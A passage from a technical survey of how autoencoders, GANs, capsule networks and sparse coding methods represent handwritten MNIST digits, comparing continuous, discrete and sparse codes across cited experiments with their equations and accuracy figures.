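The table counts random codes from a Gaussian, but the codes of real images are distributed differently. In the two-digit example above, the Gaussian is more than 25 times as dense at the midpoint between the digits as the distribution of real images' codes. Random codes therefore fall in the wall between the digits far more often than the codes used to train the decoder did. Researchers call such thinly covered regions "prior holes", where the prior is the Gaussian that the penalty pulls the codes toward.

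*Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) traces these holes to the form of the penalty, which acts on each image's cloud separately and does not explicitly constrain all the clouds together. With a powerful decoder, the clouds can shrink and move apart. According to *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025), the penalty's weight controls how severe the holes are, and they are negligible when the weight is very high.

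In larger models, the holes can prevent most random samples from decoding to valid images. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) reports that codes sampled directly from the Gaussian fail to give valid images in the modern autoencoders behind popular image generators. These autoencoders can decode the codes of real images with a little noise added, but they need a separate diffusion model to supply codes for new images. Variational autoencoders therefore don't always learn a map as dense as the one for digits.

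A Gaussian cloud can also have the wrong shape for a property that varies continuously. Kalinin trained two-dimensional variational autoencoders on digits rotated by random angles. The codes of the 0s, 1s and 8s formed rings, and a code at the centre of a ring decoded to a blurred average over all rotations. A straight line between opposite points on a ring passes through this centre, just as a straight line between two slants left the half circle in the made-up example of the 7s.

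Rotating a 0, 1 or 8 through a full circle took its code around the ring twice, because these digits look almost the same upside down. In a model trained on four digits together, the code of a 3 also went around twice, even though a 3 looks different upside down. The shape of the map therefore did not simply reflect the symmetry of the digit.

van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology*, replace the Gaussian with a distribution of the appropriate shape, such as a cylinder or a torus, and can add soft holes to it. They tested the method on MNIST digits that they had rotated or shifted cyclically, so that ink leaving one side returns on the other, and found that a matching shape brings the penalty into line with the data. The approach requires knowing beforehand what varies and whether it wraps round.

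### Gradual images, sudden verdicts

Classifiers commonly use the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to turn a score s into a probability. This formula alone can make the predicted digit switch suddenly along a series of images that changes gradually. Suppose the score for "9 rather than 4" rises evenly from −15 to 15 over 31 images. The probability of a 9 then climbs from 12 to 88 percent within four of the 30 steps and hardly changes over most of the others.

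Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, measured how a classifier's activations change along such a path. The title refers to the psychological finding that people distinguish two speech sounds more easily when the sounds belong to different categories than when they belong to the same one. To look for a counterpart in networks, they used an autoencoder to interpolate between a 4 and a 9 from the MNIST test set, then fed the resulting images to a separate classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units. For each pair of neighbouring images, they computed the cosine distance between the two lists of activations, which depends on the angle between them.

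In the untrained classifier, this distance was fairly constant along the path. After training, it peaked clearly where the classifier's output changed from 4 to 9, and the effect was stronger in the second hidden layer. Averages over many paths between different digits showed the same pattern. Training had stretched the representation near the boundary and compressed it elsewhere.

In the later *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used a path of 31 images from a 4 to a 9 and a more principled measure, Fisher information. It measures how precisely an image's position on the path can be estimated from a layer's noisy activations. Averaged over ten training runs, Fisher information was again greatest near the boundary, and its curve closely matched the cosine distance curve.

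They also plotted the responses of single units along a path from a 1 to a 7. Many units changed smoothly, with their steepest slopes roughly where the classification changed, and some stayed inactive. Many gradual slopes in the same place can add up to the peak, so it does not require a unit that switches on at the boundary. The inactive units would fit the discrete view if they respond to features of other digits, but a path between two digits cannot test that. An autoencoder generated the images, so the experiment measures how a classifier responds to plausible blends, which may differ from ambiguous handwriting.

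### How much smoothness the training objective supplies

Kingma and Welling's objective includes the noise and the penalty that make the map dense, so their smooth grid is weak evidence about how networks in general represent digits. But Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* that plain autoencoders, which have neither the noise nor the penalty, also interpolate to some degree, although their objective does not require it.

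Their main test used artificial images for which the correct interpolation was known. Each image showed a 16-pixel line starting at the centre, and only the line's angle varied. A perfect interpolation would show a clean line at every step and turn it at a constant rate along the shortest route. The plain autoencoder produced some reasonable sequences, but its in-between images were less realistic than those from the other six kinds of autoencoder they compared. The variational autoencoder drew realistic lines, but their angles did not follow a smooth or short route. Its noise and penalty made the in-between images plausible without making the angle change steadily, so a dense code need not vary smoothly with the property that changes in the images.

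Berthelot and colleagues had to judge the MNIST interpolations by eye. Most of the autoencoders produced generally smooth interpolations, and the plain autoencoder was the most likely to fade one digit into the other pixel by pixel. This is modest support for the idea that networks learn smooth codes without being specifically trained to.

Berthelot and colleagues' own method directly encourages smooth transitions between images. A critic network is trained to estimate how far an image is a mixture of two others, and the autoencoder is trained to produce mixtures that the critic rates as unmixed. This version scored best on realism and smoothness in the line test. Berthelot and colleagues also sorted its MNIST codes, each 32 numbers long, into ten clusters without using the labels. The clusters matched the true digits for 94.4 percent of the images, compared with 77.6 percent for the plain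 autoencoder and 75.7 percent for the variational autoencoder. A code that supports gradual transitions between digits can therefore also form clearly separate groups.

Changing the task while keeping the same images gives the strongest evidence that the objective shapes the map. Kalinin trained a network to predict only the average brightness of each MNIST image, which reflects how much ink it contains. The codes lay almost along a single line, and different digits with similar amounts of ink could lie close together. A network trained to predict a fixed number assigned to each digit packed much of the variation within a digit into tight regions. Slant and thickness take up room on the variational autoencoder's map because the decoder needs them to copy the image.

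## Digit models that separate category from style

A continuous decoder that draws its codes from a single connected region has to produce some images that are neither 4s nor 9s. A model can avoid this if part of its code is a discrete variable c with a few values, so that going from a 4 to a 9 is a jump. The rest of the code, θ, can stay continuous and describe slant, thickness and width. Each value of c then has its own surface of images, x = f_c(θ).

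Several researchers trained models of this kind on MNIST without labels. If the switch comes to control the digit and the continuous coordinates the style, that division may reflect structure in the images. It can also result largely from the researchers' choices about how many settings the switch has and how strongly training rewards its use.

### A switch built from binary units

In *Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, Rolfe (2016) describes images of distinct types of objects, each of which can vary continuously, as lying on "disconnected smooth manifolds". Rolfe therefore used discrete variables to select a manifold and continuous variables to locate a point on it.

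The discrete part is a Boltzmann machine, a set of units z that are each 0 or 1. It gives every on/off pattern a probability proportional to

exp(zᵀWz + bᵀz),

where b sets how readily each unit turns on and W sets which units tend to be on together. Layers of continuous variables then turn the pattern into an image. No unit stands for a digit by design, so a digit can only correspond to a group of patterns that W makes likely.

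Binary units are an obstacle to training, which relies on small changes having small effects. Rolfe's solution pairs each unit with a continuous value ζ, which is exactly 0 when the unit is off and lies between 0 and 1 when it is on. The decoder receives only ζ. If the encoder turns the unit on with probability q, the model draws a random number ρ between 0 and 1. It sets ζ to 0 if ρ is below 1 − q, and otherwise to

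ζ = (1/β) log[ ((ρ + q − 1)/q)(e^β − 1) + 1 ],

where β is a fixed constant. With β = 3 and ρ = 0.5, for example, raising q from 0.80 to 0.81 raises ζ from 0.700 to 0.706, so training can adjust q gradually. The resulting ζ behaves like a discrete feature.

To see what the patterns meant, Rolfe repeatedly resampled the units of a trained Boltzmann machine and generated images after every 100 rounds. The digit usually stayed the same for many images in a row, and moving between groups of patterns took at least tens of thousands of rounds. Most groups matched one digit, but the groups for 3 and 5 lay close together or overlapped, as did those for 4 and 9.

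These groups emerged without labels, but the model described MNIST digits almost as well without them. The full model's average log-likelihood on MNIST images with randomly binarised pixels was −80.15 (higher is better), compared with −81.74 for the best earlier model in Rolfe's comparison. Removing the Boltzmann machine, and with it the groups, lowered the score by only 0.09, about as much as the score varied between training runs. On Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets, removing it lowered the score by 0.69.

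### A code that another network can read back

InfoGAN, which Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) introduced, is a generative adversarial network with a more explicit switch. Besides the usual random noise, its generator receives a ten-way code, with each setting equally likely, and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. An ordinary generator has no reason to use these codes, because it only has to produce images that pass for real. InfoGAN therefore also rewards the mutual information between the code c and the image x,

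I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x),

which is the amount by which seeing the image reduces the uncertainty about the code.

The mutual information between the code and the image is hard to compute exactly, so another network, Q, estimates the code from the image. The average of log Q(c | x), plus the entropy H(c), is a lower bound on the mutual information, and training raises it. For ten equally likely settings, H(c) is log 10 = 2.30. The bound is 2.20 if Q always assigns the correct setting a probability of 0.9, and 0 if it assigns all ten equal probability. On MNIST the bound quickly reached 2.30.

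Reaching the maximum proves only that the ten settings produce distinguishable images. Ten levels of stroke thickness could produce the same score. The evidence about digits comes from a separate check. Chen and colleagues matched each setting to a digit and used the code to classify MNIST images, with an error rate of 5 percent. One of the mistakes they show is a 7 classified as a 9.

The two continuous codes came to control rotation and width. As a digit rotated or widened, the generator also adjusted details such as thickness so that it still looked natural. The generator produced sensible digits for code values from −2 to 2, twice the range used in training.

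Chen and colleagues described their ideal outcome in advance as a ten-way variable for the digit and continuous variables for its angle and thickness. They gave the model variables of these types and trained it without labels. The ten-way variable came to represent digit identity and one continuous variable came to represent angle, but the other represented width instead of thickness.

### A separate quota for the category

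Dupont (2018), in *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations*, added a ten-way discrete variable to a variational autoencoder with ten continuous coordinates. The model, JointVAE, approximates this variable with ten positive numbers that sum to one, usually with one close to one. This keeps the code continuous enough to train.

At first the trained models made no use of the switch. Dupont tried limiting the total information in the code and raising the limit gradually, but the continuous coordinates took up all of it. The version that worked has a separate target for each part and minimises

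−log p(x | z, c) + γ|KL_z − C_z| + γ|KL_c − C_c|.

KL_z and KL_c are penalties that limit how much information the continuous and categorical parts can carry. Training gradually raises their targets, C_z and C_c, from zero, while γ controls how closely the penalties must follow them. The categorical target stops at log 10, which KL_c reaches only if the encoder assigns every image to one setting with certainty. Even a 4 with a nearly closed top has to go firmly into one group. JointVAE's categories are therefore sharp because of the objective, and their sharpness is not evidence that handwriting has sharp categories.

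The model's discrete variable came to control which digit appeared, and separate continuous variables controlled angle, width and stroke thickness. On test images, the discrete variable identified the digit with 88.7 percent accuracy. Digit identity was the first property to appear during training, probably because, as Dupont suggests, it reduces the reconstruction error most. A purely continuous model failed to separate digit from style over a wide range of training settings.

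### When ten settings are not ten digits

Dupont gave the switch ten settings because MNIST has ten digits. With fewer settings, the model tended to merge similar digits, such as 4 with 9 or 5 with 8. With more, it tended to divide a digit by writing style, separating 2s with a curl at the bottom from plain 2s, and 7s with a middle stroke from 7s without one. The number of settings determined how finely the model divided the images into visually distinct groups, so these results don't show that ten is the natural number of groups.

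Ten settings do not reliably produce the ten digits either. JointVAE was one of the baselines in two later studies, Jeong and Song (2019), *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement*, and Choi, Hwang and Kang (2020), *Discond-VAE*. Both trained it repeatedly and measured how often the switch agreed with the digit. Jeong and Song also tested their own model, CascadeVAE:

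| Model and experimenters | Continuous coordinates | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| JointVAE, Jeong and Song | 10 | 68.6% | 82.3% |
| JointVAE, Jeong and Song | 4 | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| JointVAE, Choi and colleagues | 10 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| JointVAE, Choi and colleagues | 4 | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| CascadeVAE, Jeong and Song | 10 | 81.4% | 97.3% |
| CascadeVAE, Jeong and Song | 4 | 84.2% | 96.4% |

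These accuracies count each setting as the digit it most often contains. If two equally common digits share a setting, half of its images count as errors, which lowers overall accuracy by ten percentage points. An accuracy of 69 percent is therefore equivalent to about three such mergers. Dupont's 88.7 percent is higher than the best result in either set of reruns with ten continuous coordinates.

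CascadeVAE scored higher, but its designers also gave it more guidance. For each image, the model tries all ten settings of the switch in the decoder and favours the one that reconstructs the image best, with a penalty if too many images in a batch share a setting. This penalty encourages groups of equal size, which suits MNIST because its digits are about equally common. On MNIST, the switch is also available from the start of training, while a separate, heavy penalty suppresses the continuous coordinates. Training relaxes that second penalty for one coordinate every 10,000 steps, so the switch can account for the largest differences between images before the coordinates can.

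On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of ten kinds of clothing, Jeong and Song found mean accuracies of 56 to 58 percent for CascadeVAE and about 51 percent for JointVAE. Some of its labels, such as shirt and T-shirt, describe items that look very similar. A ten-way switch matches human categories much better when those categories look distinct. The best runs on MNIST show that the switch can encode digit identity, but selecting those runs by accuracy requires the labels that the models were trained without.

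Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can, in general, recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

A model might have a switch for the digit and an independent coordinate for slant. If we renumber the switch for right-leaning digits only, setting 3 can produce left-leaning 3s and right-leaning 2s, setting 4 left-leaning 4s and right-leaning 3s, and so on, with setting 0 producing left-leaning 0s and right-leaning 9s. The switch alone no longer determines the digit, but the settings are still equally common at every slant and the model generates exactly the same images as before. InfoGAN's reward would also be the same, because the setting can still be inferred from the image.

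A continuous decoder makes this arrangement unlikely, because setting 3 would have to jump from a 3 to a 2 as the slant passed through upright. Mixing two continuous properties requires no jump, since one coordinate could make strokes thicker as the digit widens and another could make them thinner. This may explain why models often separate digit identity more cleanly than they separate styles from each other. When Dupont compared the two models, InfoGAN separated the digit from its angle and width but left width and thickness mixed.

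The theorem does not imply that the successful runs were accidental. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that the right assumptions can exploit. For MNIST, that structure probably includes the visible differences between digits, and the assumptions include a smooth decoder and a categorical variable with ten values.

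### Length for presence, direction for style

Training with labels can determine which part of the code represents the digit. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) uses labels to train a classifier whose units are grouped into capsules. The last layer has one capsule for each digit, and each capsule outputs a vector of 16 numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that the digit is present, and its direction describes how the digit looks.

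A probability cannot exceed one, so the network shortens each capsule's total input s without turning it:

v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) · (s / ‖s‖).

Inputs of length 1/3, 1 and 3 become outputs of length 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Training penalises the correct digit's capsule if its length is below 0.9, and any absent digit's capsule if its length is above 0.1.

The digit capsules take their inputs from 1,152 smaller capsules that respond to local patterns. Each smaller capsule uses learned weights to predict the vector of every digit capsule. Over three rounds, the network gives more weight to predictions that agree with the digit capsule's current output. A capsule that detects a loop and one that detects a stem would therefore reinforce each other if both predict a 6 with the same slant.

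The model learns style through a second, much weaker training objective. A decoder has to reconstruct the image from the correct digit's vector alone, with the other nine set to zero. This gives each digit its own style space. Adding the reconstruction objective reduced the test error from 0.35 to 0.25 percent. An ordinary convolutional network with about four times as many parameters had an error of 0.39 percent.

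To find out what the 16 numbers represented, Sabour and colleagues changed them one at a time and decoded the result. Some numbers controlled stroke thickness, skew or width, and others controlled a combination of such properties. Some affected only part of a digit, such as the tail of a 2. For a 6, one number controlled the height of the upper stroke and another controlled the size of the loop.

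The capsule network was also more accurate than a convolutional network on unfamiliar distortions. Sabour and colleagues trained both to about 99.2 percent accuracy on digits that varied only in position and natural handwriting style. On digits with small added rotations, stretches and shears, the capsule network scored 79 percent and the convolutional network 66 percent. The two networks differ in several ways, so separating presence from style may not be the cause of this gap.

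The capsule resembles Olah's multidimensional feature, with length as the intensity and direction as the meaning. Block-sparse featurizers, a recent relative of sparse autoencoders, also pair a presence signal with internal coordinates. But in the capsule network, length has this role because the shortening formula and the labels impose it. The experiment shows that a network can represent digits accurately in this form, but gives little reason to expect that a network without capsules would do so.

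### Styles that only some digits have

JointVAE assumes that category and style are independent, so it has no natural way to represent style properties that only some digits have. For example, a 1 has no loop, and only a 7 can have a bar through its stem. A coordinate for loop size would have to control something else, or nothing, when the category is 1.

Choi and colleagues' Discond-VAE has two sets of continuous coordinates: "public" ones, which are independent of the category, and "private" ones, which have a separate distribution for each category. When the model was trained on MNIST without labels, the public coordinates learned to control angle, slant, thickness and width. One private coordinate changed the loop at the bottom of a 2, and another changed the middle stroke of a 7. The same private coordinates had small or unrelated effects on other digits.

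When JointVAE's discrete variable had more than ten settings, the model turned these same two properties, the loop of a 2 and the bar of a 7, into extra categories. A model can therefore represent them as differences of kind or of degree, depending on which variables its designer provides.

Private coordinates did not make the switch match the digit reliably. Mean accuracy on MNIST ranged from 68.6 to 75.5 percent across versions of the model. Choi and colleagues also used artificial images of squares that varied in horizontal position and ellipses that varied in vertical position. One version of Discond-VAE separated these continuous properties well, scoring 95.5 to 99.8 percent on a measure of separation, compared with about 74 percent for JointVAE. But its two-way switch agreed with the shape only 61 to 65 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

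A sparse code can handle digit-specific styles without a switch. In Variational Sparse Coding, each coordinate is exactly zero for some images and takes a continuous value for others. For each image, the encoder outputs a list γ of the probabilities that each coordinate is active, meaning nonzero. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi, 2025) uses the labels to add a penalty that grows with the difference between the γ lists of images of the same digit. As a result, all 7s, for instance, tend to activate the same coordinates.

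After training, some coordinates were active for every digit and others for only a few:

| Coordinate | Digits | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | stroke thickness |
| 18 | all | slant |
| 22 | all | vertical scale |
| 6 | 4 and 9 | height at which the strokes meet |
| 20 | 3, 5 and 8 | size of the lower curve |

The penalty explains why images of the same digit use the same coordinates, but not why 4 and 9 share a coordinate, because it never compares images of different digits. That sharing must come from the images and the rest of the training objective, and it follows visible similarities between the digits.

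The version without labels gives further support. Its coordinates 18 and 22 controlled slant and vertical scale for all digits, and its coordinate 20 changed the lower curve of 3s and 5s. But it had no general coordinate for thickness, and images of the same digit activated less consistent sets of coordinates. The two versions are probably not independent evidence, because coordinate numbering is arbitrary and the matching numbers suggest that both training runs began from the same random weights.

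These codes combine the two descriptions. A digit corresponds to a set of active coordinates, and the values of those coordinates give its style.

### Forcing the digits apart

Gradient routing instead uses labels to control which parts of a network learn from which images. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with a code of 32 numbers. The decoder always received the whole code, but corrections from images of the digits 0 to 4 passed back to the encoder only through the top half of the code, and those from 5 to 9 only through the bottom half. The objective also penalised large code values and correlations between the halves.

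To check the separation, they trained extra decoders to reconstruct all ten digits from one half of the code, without letting these decoders influence the encoder. The average error per pixel from the bottom half was low for 5–9 and high for 0–4, as intended. Other training arrangements gave very different results:

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
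| Routing with separate decoders, no penalties | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| No routing, trained on 5–9 only, with a size penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| No routing, trained on 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the encoder had never learned from the digits 0 to 4, yet its code contained enough information to reconstruct them as accurately as the digits it had learned from. Cloud and colleagues concluded that separating the digits is "unnatural" for an autoencoder and requires a specific set-up and heavy penalties. But the result concerns how much information the code contains, not how the code arranges it. A code could contain everything needed to reconstruct all ten digits and still keep them in separate regions.

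With suitable penalties, Cloud and colleagues could also divide the code into ten parts, one per digit. A member of the group extended this to a variational autoencoder whose entire code was ten numbers. Corrections from each training image passed back through only the number assigned to its digit. After training, the largest of the ten numbers identified the digit with 92.58 percent accuracy, although the objective did not reward classification. The reconstructions were poor, perhaps because ten numbers left too little room for style.

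The labels determined which digit's images trained each number, so the designer imposed the one-to-one match. After training, each number was usually largest for its own digit, which the routing did not directly require. Even getting this to work well took several attempts.

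## Sparse codes that build digits from strokes

The models in the previous section mostly treat the whole digit as one discrete choice. A discrete description can also use smaller pieces shared by several digits. A 4, a 7 and a 9 could all use one atom for a long downstroke, and a 6 and an 8 could share one for the lower loop. If training finds such strokes without anyone specifying them, that is probably the best evidence digit images can offer for separate parts. The evidence is weaker the more the strokes depend on the method's settings rather than the images.

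### Keeping the k strongest units

A standard sparse autoencoder limits its active units indirectly, through a penalty on their total strength. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, set the number directly. For each image x, training goes through four steps:

1. Compute a strength for every unit, z = Wᵀx + b. The columns of W are the atoms, so each strength reflects how well one atom matches the image.
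2. Keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero.
3. Rebuild the image as Wz + b′.
4. Measure the squared error, and pass corrections back only through the k units that took part.

If k is small early in training, the few units that match large groups of images are selected and updated, which makes them more likely to be selected again, while the others never change. Makhzani and Frey therefore started at k = 100 and lowered k steadily over the first half of training, to 15 for example, so that every unit had a reasonable chance of being selected.

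With 1,000 units trained on MNIST, the atoms grew larger as k, the number used to rebuild each digit, fell. They were very local fragments at k = 100 and longer strokes at k = 40. At k = 10 they covered so much of the digit that they no longer divided it into parts. This is probably because each atom has to supply more of the digit when fewer are used, on average a hundredth with a hundred atoms and a tenth with ten. At k = 1 the method would come close to clustering, with each atom a typical whole digit.

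The same images can therefore yield fragments, strokes or near-whole digits, depending on how many active units the experimenter allows. Makhzani and Frey compared these codes by training a linear classifier on each set. Its test error was 1.54 percent at k = 40, 1.35 percent at k = 25 and 2.10 percent at k = 10, compared with 7.20 percent on raw pixels. Medium-sized pieces were the most useful for classifying digits. But the best result came from keeping 75 units active during classification, three times as many as in training, so classification error does not identify one correct number of parts.

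The choice of k also matters outside digit images. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposed the k-sparse method for the activations of language models. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect number of active units leads to incorrect features.

### Atoms that resemble one another

The value of k does not alone determine whether a model learns strokes or whole digits. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained five recent designs on MNIST images with 1,000 atoms and k = 10. In four of them, the most frequently active atoms looked like pen strokes, although Makhzani and Frey had obtained near-whole digits with the same number of atoms and the same k. The fifth design, which uses the ordinary penalty on total strength, learned whole digits. The newer designs differ from the 2013 one in several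 ways, and the comparison does not show which difference changed the result.

One cause of such differences is how the encoder chooses its atoms. Most designs choose them all in one step. Makhzani and Frey proved that a single step picks the correct atoms if

kμ ≤ z_min / (2 z_max),

where μ is the largest overlap (dot product) between any two atoms of length one, and z_min and z_max are the smallest and largest strengths among the correct atoms. If 25 atoms are active at equal strength, no two atoms in the dictionary may overlap by more than 0.02, so all of them have to be almost perpendicular. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, but atoms for the same stroke at neighbouring slants are nowhere near meeting it.

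When atoms overlap, a one-step encoder can count the same feature twice, as the half circle of slanted 7s shows. Suppose the dictionary also has an atom w = 0.50u + 0.87v that points exactly at a slant of 20°. A 7 with that slant is d₇ + w, so two atoms describe it perfectly. But at k = 3, the encoder also selects v, "leaning right", because v overlaps with the image by 0.87. The reconstruction becomes d₇ + w + 0.87v, which has twice the correct amount of v. Training can avoid such errors by keeping the atoms dissimilar, but this makes it harder to tile a curve finely.

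Costa and colleagues' own design, based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit, chooses one atom at a time. It finds the atom that best matches the image, subtracts that atom's contribution, and looks for the best match to what remains. In the example, nothing remains after d₇ and w, so v gets a strength of zero. On MNIST, this design learned a dictionary with more similar atoms than the other four designs did, but the atoms it selected for any one image were less similar. At k = 10, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other designs levelled off.

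Its atoms also fell into two kinds. Those with the highest average strength looked like clean, idealised digits, and the encoder tended to select them first. The most frequently used atoms were strokes, which refined the result. This resembles the division into category and style, but it arose without a switch. However, the procedure itself favours this order, because the first atom has to match the whole image and later atoms only have to match what remains.

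### A sparse code for a classifier

All these dictionaries describe pixels, so their strokes are parts of handwriting and may not correspond to anything a classifier has learned. *Learning Interpretable Features with Sparse Auto-Encoders*, a student project at MIT, applied a sparse autoencoder to the activations of a small MNIST classifier. The autoencoder expanded a layer of 64 neurons into 256 units, using the usual combination of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. For one random image, 38 of the 64 neurons had activations with magnitude above 0.3, compared with 7 of the 256 units. The mean squared reconstruction error was 0.040.

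The author then tried to run the classifier on these units. A second training stage learned direct connections from the units of one layer to those of the next. These connections replaced two of the original sets of connections between neurons and were much sparser. Between the first two layers, 458 weights exceeded 0.1 in size, compared with 2,205 between the neurons. Accuracy fell from 97.8 to 94 percent, so the error rate nearly tripled.

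The author visualised the sparse units in several ways and did not find them much more interpretable than the neurons. This is one person's judgement of one small network, and the author did not systematically count the units that had a clear meaning. A layer of 64 neurons may also be large enough to represent everything that classifying ten digits requires, which would leave little superposition to undo. The author and several collaborators later applied the method to a small language model and reported interpretable units.

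### Five binary units for four digits

An active unit in these codes can still vary continuously in strength. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) restricts every hidden unit to 0 or 1, which makes its model the most strictly discrete of the digit models.

The model generates an image from the top down. Two units in the top layer turn on or off independently. Their states determine how likely each of five units in the next layer is to turn on, and those five determine how likely each pixel is to contain ink:

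P(pixel j has ink) = g(βⱼ₀ + Σ βⱼₖAₖ), with g(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Aₖ is the state of unit k. The unit adds its own fixed pattern of scores, βⱼₖ, to the pixels only when it is on.

Lee and Gu fitted the model to 20,679 images of the digits 0 to 3, each reduced to 264 black-or-white pixels. They withheld the labels, the number of classes and the positions of the pixels. One of the five units came to represent a shape like a 0, and another came to represent a pair of symmetric curves at the upper left and lower right. The other three represented different rotations. In the top layer, one unit reflected the amount of ink, and the other reflected the symmetry between the top and bottom of the image.

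They then used the labels to build a decision tree that predicts the digit from the states of the units. The results compare well with those of less restricted models:

| Model | Digit accuracy, test | Pixel reconstruction accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|
| Five binary units, no top layer | 86.2% | 79.1% |
| Five binary units and two above | 92.6% | 79.9% |
| Deep belief network (also binary) | 90.6% | 77.0% |
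| Variational autoencoder | 92.0% | 82.7% |

Random guessing among four digits would give about 25 percent accuracy, so these accuracies are not comparable with those for all ten digits. But a few on/off units preserve digit identity about as well as a continuous code does.

The model can represent only limited variation in style. Seven binary units have 2⁷ = 128 joint states, but the pixels depend directly on only five of the units, so the model has 2⁵ = 32 sets of ink probabilities. If the four digits share these equally, each has eight, and an average state has to cover about 650 training images. Eight states can record three yes-or-no properties, such as leaning or upright, thick or thin, and wide or narrow, but they cannot express a slant halfway between two states. The model can generate different images from one state, but it draws each pixel independently, which adds speckle. Tilting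 a stroke requires many pixels to change together, and the model can do this only by switching to another state.

Hein and Audibert's estimates for these four digits were between 8 and 14 dimensions, so 32 states can only sample the variation sparsely. More units would sample it more densely. Forty binary units have slightly more than 10¹² states, enough to distinguish every combination of twelve properties at ten levels each. But units that jointly recorded such levels would work like the bits of a measured value, and a single unit need not correspond to a visible part.

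Lee and Gu also proved that the data determine the model's parameters uniquely, apart from the order of the units, provided that each unit influences enough units or pixels in the layer below. The proof assumes that the data come from a model of this kind, so it does not contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. Real handwriting almost certainly does not come from seven switches, so the proof cannot show that the five patterns are the true parts of handwriting.

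### A different number of coordinates for each image

A 1 probably takes fewer numbers to describe than an 8, but a k-sparse autoencoder uses the same number, k, for both. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) kept continuous coordinates and had the encoder select which ones to use for each image.

The starting point was the variational autoencoder, in which an unneeded coordinate settles at μ = 0 and σ = 1 and sends the decoder pure noise. The decoder has to ignore that noise, and the simplest way is to give the coordinate a weight of zero. But the same weights apply to every image, so a coordinate that the decoder ignores for 1s can't be used for 8s either. Ordinary variational autoencoders therefore tend to use one fixed set of coordinates for all images.

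The new model, VAEase, changes one line. Instead of z, the decoder receives

z̃ = (1 − σ) · z,

calculated separately for each coordinate. When σ is 1, the result is exactly 0, whatever the noise was. When σ is 0.05 and z is 2, the result is 1.9, so a coordinate in use passes through almost unchanged. The decoder no longer has to ignore anything permanently, and a coordinate can be active for one image and silent for the next.

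Lu and colleagues proved a guarantee for data that lie on several manifolds of dimensions r₁, r₂ and so on. If the code has at least as many coordinates as these dimensions add up to, then the best possible solution, in the limit of vanishing decoder noise, reconstructs the data perfectly. It also uses exactly rᵢ active coordinates for almost every point on the i-th manifold. The proof concerns the best solution, which training may not reach, so they also tested the model on artificial manifolds with known dimensions:

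| True dimensions | k-sparse | Variational | VAEase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 (flat) | 10, 10, 7 | 13, 13, 13 | 5, 4, 4 |
| 5, 5, 10, 10 (curved) | 10, 12, 18, 19 | 17, 21, 20, 19 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |

The first k-sparse result is possible even though k was 4, because each point used four units but different points on the same flat surface used different sets of four. This tiling makes a single surface look like a collection of several features.

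On MNIST, VAEase improved only slightly on the variational autoencoder. Lu and colleagues report that it used an average of 16.2 active coordinates, compared with 18.0 for the variational autoencoder, with nearly equal reconstruction errors (9.71 and 9.81). A k-sparse autoencoder with k set to 16 had an error of 10.1. The difference was larger on Fashion-MNIST, where VAEase used 12.4 coordinates and the variational autoencoder used 18.1, again with nearly equal errors.

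The sets of active coordinates give a more direct test of whether each digit has its own surface with its own coordinates. Lu and colleagues counted the coordinates that were active for one image in a pair but not for the other. On MNIST the average difference was 0.31 coordinates for two images of the same digit and 0.49 for images of different digits. The active coordinates therefore depended somewhat on the digit, but about 16 were active and almost all of them were the same for every digit. If the model had reproduced Hein and Audibert's dimensions, the sets for two different digits would differ by at least two coordinates on average. On Fashion-MNIST the differences were 0.68 within a class and 2.11 between classes, so the model adapted more to the type of image there.

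The guarantee may not apply to MNIST. The dimensions Hein and Audibert give for the ten digits add up to 119, but the model had only 32 coordinates. If each digit has its own surface, the model had to reuse coordinates across digits, perhaps for properties such as slant and thickness.

Lu and colleagues also tested VAEase on artificial digits from an image generator trained on MNIST. The generator had 16 random inputs, so its images could have at most 16 dimensions. VAEase estimated 14.9, while the diffusion method of Stanczuk and colleagues gave 106 and another diffusion method gave 170. This weakens the idea that the large diffusion estimates for real digits come from fine variation in the grey edges of strokes, because the artificial images cannot vary in more than 16 ways at any scale. The artificial digits closely resemble real ones, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that about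 16 is also reasonable for MNIST. That inference is weaker, since a generator can produce convincing digits while missing some of the ways in which real ones vary.

### Strokes as landmarks on a surface

If many atoms tile one surface, it should be possible to recover the surface from the atoms. *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) develops a method for this. It starts from the fact that a sparse code has no order. A dictionary may contain atoms for an edge at 15° and at 30°, but the code does not mark them as neighbours. As an edge turns, the image changes smoothly, but the code changes erratically because one unit fades and another becomes active.

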